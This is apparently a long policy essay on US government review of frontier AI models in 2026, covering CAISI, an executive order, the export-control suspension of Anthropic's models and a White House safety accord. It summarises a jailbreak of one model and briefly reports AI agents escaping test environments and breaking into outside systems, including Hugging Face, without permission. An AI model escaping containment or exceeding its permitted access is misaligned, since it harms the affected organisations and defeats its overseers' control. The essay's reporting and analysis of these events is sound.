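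In November the Associated Press reported that the center, by then renamed, had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent head. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the White House would alter or mute unwelcome findings, according to the report, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Others thought closer ties to the president might bring the center more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

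### What outsiders cannot check

The government has not published the text of any of the five agreements, so outsiders don't know how early a company must supply a model, how long the testers keep it, or whether the company has promised to do anything if the testers find a serious problem. NIST says the drafters left room to respond quickly to advances in AI. That flexibility is useful, but it could also mean that the agreements specify very little.

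CAISI has kept most of its methods and results for American models private. It did publish reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K3, which were easier to release because anyone can download those models and CAISI did not need the developers' cooperation. As a result, CAISI has told the public more about Chinese models than about the American models it can test before release.

Transformer doubts that CAISI has much influence. It says that no company or agency is legally required to listen to the center, and that the center's evaluations seem to have had little effect on the government's decision in June to restrict two Anthropic models. It also notes that the safety reports OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI.

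Funding may explain part of the difference. According to Transformer, CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, a third of it from a loan, while UK AISI had almost six times as much funding and more than three times the staff. The comparison is still only suggestive, because companies choose what goes into their reports and could not publish classified findings. CAISI did find flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and OpenAI fixed them.

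It is harder to establish whether a test has ever changed a launch. Suppose CAISI had tested Heron, the imaginary model that finds flaws in hospital software, and the company had quietly spent two extra weeks building a better filter. If the company had not yet announced a launch date, the public would have seen an ordinary release. It would have seen the same thing if CAISI had missed the danger, or if the company had ignored CAISI's warning. The published record of the American agreements is consistent with all three cases.

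After each launch, CAISI could publish a short statement saying which version it tested and for how long, whether it found a serious problem, and whether the developer dealt with it before release. This information would not show anyone how to carry out an attack. The American and British institutes published far more about the results of their joint tests in 2024, though they did not say what the developers had changed.

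## June and July 2026: a voluntary order and a compulsory suspension

By mid-May 2026 the White House had turned its idea of advance clearance for new models into a draft executive order on voluntary review. The draft would have let agencies study new models for 90 days before release, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. President Trump planned to sign it on 21 May. Frazier and Rozenshtein recount that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks opposed the draft and OpenAI supported it, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026).

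According to SiliconANGLE, the draft also asked participating companies to give operators of critical infrastructure early access. It disclaimed any licensing requirement in the same words as the final order, but opponents feared that a voluntary system would turn into licensing. On 2 June Trump signed a revised version without a ceremony. It cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House posted that day, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

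### Section 3, clause by clause

Most of Executive Order 14409 tells federal agencies to strengthen their own cyber defences. Section 3, which deals with developers, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a review process, and gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consulting role.

Clause (a) of the Federal Register text directs the agencies to build a classified benchmark for models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes this determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to learn the threshold or its own model's score. The clause covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall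 outside it.

Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework in three parts. First, a developer can, but need not, ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered.

The second part lets the developer give the government early access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", not before its public release. News reports often get this wrong. For example, the Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes a review of up to a month before public release. Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model that finds flaws in hospital software, plans to give it to selected hospitals and software firms on 1 February and to the public on 1 March. The government's 30 days would start on 2 January, about two months before the public launch. The order sets no minimum gap between the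 partners' access and the public's, so the developer could also release Heron to the public a day after the partners got it. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that gave officials only two days would still meet the order's terms.

In the third part of the order, the developer and the government "collaborate" to choose the trusted partners, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure. The order does not specify who decides if they disagree. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that the same idea in the May draft gives officials a way to favor some companies over others, since a company left off the list may be less prepared for new attacks.

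Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from citing section 3 as their authority for such a requirement, but it does not ban licensing, because section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that felt forced to wait for approval could not sue under clause (c).

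The Congressional Research Service points out two practical problems. The order provides no new money, and it would collect sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems, which would make those systems an attractive target for hackers.

### The suspension of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order and long before agencies had designed the framework. The two share an underlying model. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and limited Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing.

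Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak for Fable 5 and told the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

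The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the president, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Almost all of these accounts come from people with a side in the dispute, and no published record of the calls settles it.

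At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and it threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

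### Whether the government had tested the models

The US government had tested at least Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) names the government and UK AISI among the testers who together spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards in the preceding weeks. A person close to the company told Reuters the same, in a report that iTnews ran as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Sources also told Fox Business that officials had said the release would be the first test case for the new executive order, so they knew it was coming.

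It is less certain that the government approved the launch. The person who spoke to Reuters said it had. A source close to Anthropic told Axios only that the company had notified the government several times and that the government "did not object". No law required approval, and a tester who reports no serious problem has not necessarily agreed to a release.

Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, one agency wanted to restrict the models while others were helping to test them, and Anthropic could not rely on any single office's answer. The accounts of the testing do not include its length, which versions officials received or what they found.

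### A dispute over one jailbreak

According to Reuters, Lutnick's letter mentioned an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details. Officials explained the jailbreak to the company and the press separately.

According to Anthropic, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The model found a few known, minor vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

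A jailbreak matters mainly if it gives an attacker something that existing tools do not, and by that measure Amazon's finding seems to have been minor. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions any defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

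Officials described the jailbreak as much more serious. Sacks wrote that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", Rozenshtein reports, and administration officials told Fox Business that it opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. They published no evidence for either claim. Their worry was still reasonable in one respect, because only the safeguards separated hundreds of millions of users from a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release unprotected, and a minor bypass could lead to a serious one. Anthropic had said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, but it expected someone to find one eventually.

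### "Is-informed" letters

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter. Most export controls are public rules that apply to every company, but in an is-informed letter the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, and although the company can apply for a licence, it breaks the law if it exports without one.

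The department's underlying power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. The letters often precede broader public restrictions. They are quick partly because they need few approvals. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that the letters, unlike licence applications, do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

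The letter to Anthropic was unusually broad in two ways. It cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses and users connected with specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but it applied to foreigners of every nationality, so a British bank and a Canadian student lost access too. It also covered people who only used the models. Unlike a chip customer, who receives the chip itself, someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers.

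Lawyers therefore asked whether using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States controlled technology counts as an export to that person's home country only if the company "releases" the technology. The bureau said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Fable users do not see the model's weights, architecture or source code.

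According to the essay, the government's best reply is to point to distillation, which means training a new model on a very large number of another model's answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But it would be odd to treat distillation differently from compiled programs, which the export rules exclude from this kind of control even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from them.

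Rozenshtein considers the authority plausible on its face. Weights are clearly controlled technology, and the government could argue that a model's answers are too if they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That would still not obviously justify blocking every foreigner from asking the model anything. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI went further, telling Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". The government's power looks stronger over copies of the weights than over ordinary customers, who were most of the people affected.

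Four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology for control. It also asked for the technical evidence, whether other models had the same ability, and what would persuade the department to lift the restriction. On 23 June, Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court. The department lifted it a week later, which left little time for a judge to rule on the challenge.

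### How access returned

Officials gave different conditions for lifting the restriction, only one of which Anthropic could act on. Sacks said the administration wanted to lift it once the company had patched the jailbreak. On the day of the letter, however, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

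Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, or to its own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) put the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed off the market, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, returned first because the government could identify everyone who would use it.

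The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July. Mythos 5 was still available only to approved organisations, and Anthropic was negotiating with the government over access for the rest of its partners.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think this of the old ones, its view is hard to reconcile with the urgency of the suspension.

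Anthropic also promised to give government partners expanded early access to any future model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, together with the model's safeguards. It would assign staff to work beside the government's testers, provide computing power for their research and tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. Anthropic presented these promises as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation. But it negotiated them while the government was keeping Anthropic's best product off the market, so they are weak evidence of what a company would offer voluntarily.

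The dispute had also exposed a gap in the standards, since nobody had an agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed a scale based on four questions, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
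- How easily can someone find or obtain it?

According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first question. A company has an interest in a scale that rates jailbreaks of its own models as minor, but officials could use the same questions and publish different answers.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been previewing its next model, GPT-5.6, to the government for about a month when two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to limit the release to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

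OpenAI complied, opening a limited preview to about 20 companies on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. It wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each company, and that OpenAI had expected a staggered release but not one so severe. Sam Altman, its chief executive, began a post about the change with "Bad news".

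OpenAI's product announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, defenders and foreign partners. OpenAI went along with it as a short-term step because it thought this was the best way to reach a wide release within weeks while officials worked out a repeatable process under the executive order.

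The model was strong at hacking, but OpenAI reported limits. In tests on the code of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" level in its own safety framework. The company conceded that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this as one reason for a phased release.

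CAISI tested the model further during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. A White House official denied this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted", and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. According to Fortune (2026), the company itself said it had received a green light from government leaders, and Altman said it had made many changes during talks with officials, including Lutnick and Bessent.

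The episode is the clearest public case of an American review delaying a launch. The review may also have made the model safer, but outsiders cannot tell which changes mattered without a list of them.

### Suspicion of selective treatment

Many people suspected that the government had acted against Fable 5 because of who made it. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon named it a supply-chain risk, a label that the government had never before applied to an American business. A federal judge temporarily blocked both measures on 27 March, according to Defense One's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control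 order*. (The litigation continued, and in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, although a California court had found a parallel one unconstitutional, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.)

Some officials encouraged the suspicion. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, celebrated the June directive as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. The government also left GPT-5.5 on the market, although Anthropic said that model could do everything shown in Amazon's report. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the level that Mythos had set. That distinction is coherent if the concern was the underlying model's power, but it does not answer Anthropic's point about what the jailbreak had unlocked.

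The government also had a newer reason to mistrust Anthropic, unrelated to weapons contracts. Anthropic had given it a list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos. After officials approved the list, Anthropic told them that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it cut off the company promptly when asked, but the Washington Post reported that the episode had damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic.

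OpenAI had much better relations with the administration than Anthropic did, so the restriction of GPT-5.6 two weeks later weakens the theory that the administration was only punishing an enemy. But OpenAI received a request before launch and had time to negotiate, while Anthropic received an order with penalties after its product was in use. Officials attribute the difference to Anthropic's "recklessness". Without published criteria, outsiders can't check whether officials would have treated OpenAI the same way in the same position.

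### Licensing without a licence

When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that its voluntary programme was a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". After the limits on GPT-5.6, he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that events had proved him right. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved.

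Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress reaches the same conclusion from the political left. He accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the steps add up to one, because the suspension of Fable 5 implicitly threatened every other developer, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a launch plan it openly disliked. He also worries about favouritism. An administration could secretly give one political party's committee early access to a new model and refuse the other, or hold back one company's model while allowing the release of a model from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Conner does not claim that either has happened, and he allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

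The administration's defence is that officials believed a model with exceptional hacking ability had become available to anyone who could get past its safeguards, and that a slow response could have been useless. They used a power that Congress had already given the Commerce Department, and Sacks said they used it "reluctantly", after the company had failed to act. They did not create a formal licence for AI models. Developers may release a model without asking, and testing under the order is voluntary. Kessler also denied that Jassy had prompted the decision, telling the committee that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

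The first part of this defence is stronger than the last. A government that believes a product is about to enable serious cyberattacks should be able to stop it quickly, and Anthropic itself says that officials should have the power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent, fair and set out in law. But officials have undermined the claim that companies remain free to ignore the government. One told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's pathway.

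For the most capable models, that has nearly the same effect as licensing, even if it is not licensing in law. The critics' case is weaker for the rest of the market, because the administration did not extend the restrictions to less capable models or announce that every frontier developer had to wait. The evidence is also limited to two cases in a month, both involving companies with other reasons to keep officials happy.

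By mid-July the government was influencing who got access to new models as well as when they launched. Officials were deciding which organisations could join Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access programmes, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). That article relays a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources. The White House again called participation voluntary. Under the executive order, partners were to be chosen jointly within a framework that agencies did not finish until August.

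## August to December 2026: the unpublished US framework and the White House accord

Executive Order 14409 gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of new models. On 3 August 2026 a White House official said the agencies had met the deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

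Pressure for a review had grown in July, when OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the agents had been evaluating an unreleased model, so a review just before launch might have come too late.

### What officials have said

The official, whom Axios does not name, said the administration was working with "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Asked about secrecy, the official said officials would not "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

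This implies that the framework is unclassified, but it does little to explain why the public can't read it. The executive order makes the cyber benchmark and the threshold for covered models secret, but it neither classifies the framework nor requires anyone to publish it. Three people familiar with the discussions said the White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The White House declined to comment.

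Google, OpenAI and Anthropic read a draft of the framework in late July and sent back edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). On 4 August White House staff went through the finished framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, though a source said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework.

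Officials had good reason to consult the three leading developers, which know how long a test takes and what could leak. But those developers got to edit rules their competitors could not see.

### What reporters have learned

Accounts of the framework's contents come from unnamed people whom officials briefed. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing these people, reports that the framework covers closed-source models, whose weights stay with the developer, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Axios and Nolan both report that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

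If these accounts are right, the framework's definition differs from the executive order's, which covers any model whose cyber capabilities pass the classified threshold. A closed model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order's definition but might meet the framework's. An open-weight model that was excellent at hacking would meet the order's definition but might fall outside the framework's. Nobody has publicly explained how the two definitions relate.

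As reported, the review begins when a developer chooses to submit a model, preferably a version close to the one it will release. Officials from several agencies then examine the model for up to 30 days in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of everyone who uses it. In mid-August the White House was still working out what NIST and CISA would do, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

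The results of testing a nearly finished model still apply at launch. But with launch only weeks away, the company has less time to fix a serious problem and more reason to resist fixing it.

Two of the reported terms are ambiguous. The first is when the 30 days begin. Axios and Nolan describe them as the 30 days before release, whereas the order counts back from the day trusted partners receive the model. For Heron, the imaginary model that finds flaws in hospital software, the government's access could start on 30 January under the press accounts and on 2 January under the order. The framework may have changed the order's rule, or the people describing the framework may have simplified it.

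The second is a limit on which "employees" can use a model during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's staff, which would be a considerable restriction, since AI companies use their unreleased models for their own work. It could also mean government employees, which would fit the order's instruction that agencies write rules on confidentiality and insider risk for the government's access.

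Neither Axios nor Nolan reports what happens if the reviewers find something dangerous. A developer would presumably want to know that before deciding whether to take part.

### Open-weight models

The framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them. This protects researchers and businesses that already depend on such models. Restricting a model after release would achieve little anyway, because copies would already be circulating.

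Excluding unreleased open models is harder to justify. An early warning is more useful for these models because a developer cannot recall published weights. Campus Technology argues that the exclusion will become difficult to defend if open models approach the hacking abilities of closed ones.

Nolan points out that it also leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. A voluntary American review would probably not have reached those models anyway, because their developers have little reason to hand them to the NSA. The exclusion therefore mainly affects American developers of open models. Some don't know whether they may submit a model, and some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

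### Calls to publish

Five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand wrote to the administration as the framework was being finished. They supported action against dangerous models but asked how officials would decide when a model was dangerous enough to restrict, and which legal powers they would use. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability too risky to release, whether independent experts could help with the benchmark, and how a company could present its own evidence or appeal. These were practical questions after the June suspension of Anthropic's models, because a company in the same position would still not know where to send a rebuttal.

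On 9 September a coalition including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Public Citizen asked President Trump to publish the framework. The coalition accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts, but argued that secrecy disadvantaged smaller and open-source developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers had largely missed the August preview.

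Large companies have an advantage because a developer that knows the review's terms can schedule a launch around them and prepare a secure copy of the model in advance. A rival might learn the terms only after building a model capable enough to interest officials. Sources told Axios that developers of less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework, so for now this affects few companies.

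Federal agencies also faced a lawsuit over the framework by early September. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, describes allegations that the administration could use it to hide corruption. The framework's secrecy makes such allegations hard to confirm or refute. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reports that two Democratic senators wrote to the administration in October to ask about the industry's influence on the framework.

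The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Press accounts partly answer the first two questions. The administration had reversed its request that developers keep new models from British testers before release, which suggests that there is no general ban on sharing with foreign governments, but doesn't show how the framework treats allies.

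### The NSA director's two roles

Under the executive order, the NSA director makes the final decision on where to set the threshold for a covered model and whether a particular model crosses it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, argues that this concentrates too much authority in one place, because nobody outside has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. The officials the director must consult can only advise, and they all work for the same president.

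A testing mistake could easily go unnoticed. Suppose the threshold requires a model to break into a test network without help, and Heron fails because a tool in the test keeps crashing. The NSA might conclude that Heron is not a covered model. The developer may never learn its score, and outside researchers can't rerun a classified test. A benchmark could also be too easy, leading officials to treat an ordinary model as dangerous and delay its release unnecessarily.

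Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do research for the government under long-term contracts. They already work on AI and cybersecurity. Because their agreements restrict outside work, they do not depend on fees from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services.

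Liu concedes that another assessor would take time and resources. She thinks this is manageable because the centres already have government contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. She is probably right about money, but time is a bigger problem because the whole review lasts at most 30 days. The centres could avoid much of the delay by checking the benchmark in advance and then repeating only a sample of the tests on each model.

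The centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. Liu counts their existing relationships with the agencies that run the benchmark as an advantage. Those relationships would help the centres start quickly, but might also make a centre reluctant to tell the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, that its test was badly designed. Representative Lori Trahan would go further and move oversight of frontier AI to a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", Nolan reports. Outside assessors still seem better than no check, because one with a clearance could at least find the crashing tool.

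The order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Liu's second proposal is that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. One criterion might be that it maintains software used in many hospitals and can distribute a patch within days. An organisation that officials had turned down could then show that it qualified, and favouritism would be easier to spot. The government could publish the criteria without naming the partners, because their early access might make them targets for thieves.

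### How much needs to be secret

The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark classified. Its tasks may draw on unfixed flaws known to the government. An adversary could also learn from them which attacks officials fear most. Secrecy stops developers from training their models on the tasks. If the exact threshold were public, a developer that wanted to avoid review could aim for a score just below it.

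These arguments apply to the contents of the tests, but not to the length of the review, the officials in charge, the criteria for partners or a company's right to object. Schools publish the date and rules of an exam without publishing the questions. The administration could release the framework with the sensitive passages removed, and the White House official's remark suggests that classification is not preventing this.

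Publishing the framework would make it harder for officials to change the rules quickly or make an exception when a model surprised them. But much of the objection to the June suspension was that officials had this freedom.

### The autumn releases

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out after agencies had finished the framework. They are closed frontier models made by two of the companies that edited the draft, so they seem to fit the reported definition. But whether the NSA director designated any of them as covered depends on the secret threshold.

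A model's launch does not show whether officials tested it first, because customers see the same release either way. A system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, is more informative if it names the agency, the dates of access and the version tested. A statement that the company "worked with the US government" could describe a full review, a two-day check or a briefing without any testing.

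### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that Trump published on Truth Social. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House called SpaceX in its December statement. Meta and Nvidia were not among the five developers with CAISI testing agreements in May. Microsoft had such an agreement but did not sign the accord.

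Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also make sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
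2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The attention to hacking followed incidents disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The accord's controls apply during training, well before a company would submit a model under the August framework, so they cover a danger that the framework reportedly does not.

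In another respect, the accord is weaker than the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024 not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold they had set. The accord's reported terms require companies to fix problems but do not include a promise to hold back a model they cannot fix.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

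### The December timetable

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs, met the six companies and agreed some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from the White House's statement:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
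|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

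The deadlines make it possible to check some of the promises. In January, anyone can ask a company to name its auditor. But a company can meet the first auditing deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, because the timetable gives no date for finishing an audit. The board meeting is an even weaker commitment, since companies only "will aim" to hold it, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

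The value of the audits will depend on details that the reported terms leave to the companies. An auditor with deep access could find out why a company's tests had missed a dangerous ability, but an audit could also be limited to a week of checking that the company has written policies. Each company also chooses its own auditor, which gives the auditor an incentive to report favorably.

### Access and enforcement

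The reported terms give the government no right to test a model or see an audit. The auditors and the internal teams report to a committee of the company's board. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. Officials may learn a good deal through the forum, but only what the companies decide to tell them.

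If Heron's developer had signed the accord, its outside auditor might discover that the company's cyber tests were too weak to reveal what Heron can do. The auditor would tell the board committee, which would be responsible for getting the tests fixed. The accord would not give CAISI the right to run its own tests or the hospitals the right to a warning. If the board launched Heron anyway, the company would be breaking a promise to fix known problems, but the accord would give officials no power to stop the launch.

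The accord includes no penalty for a company that breaks it. The company could suffer bad publicity and lose the administration's goodwill, which has mattered more since the suspension of Fable 5. Officials could also use export controls or another existing power if they thought a model was dangerous. But they could do that before companies signed the accord, and it includes no guarantee that a company that keeps its promises would be protected.

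## 2025 to 2026: British testing without a right of access

UK AISI has plenty of money and staff, but British law gives it no right to examine a model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. The institute's website says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written in December 2025 by the institute's director at the time, reports that it had tested more than 30 of the world's most advanced models. That was about twice the total at the start of the year, though it includes models that were already public when the institute tested them.

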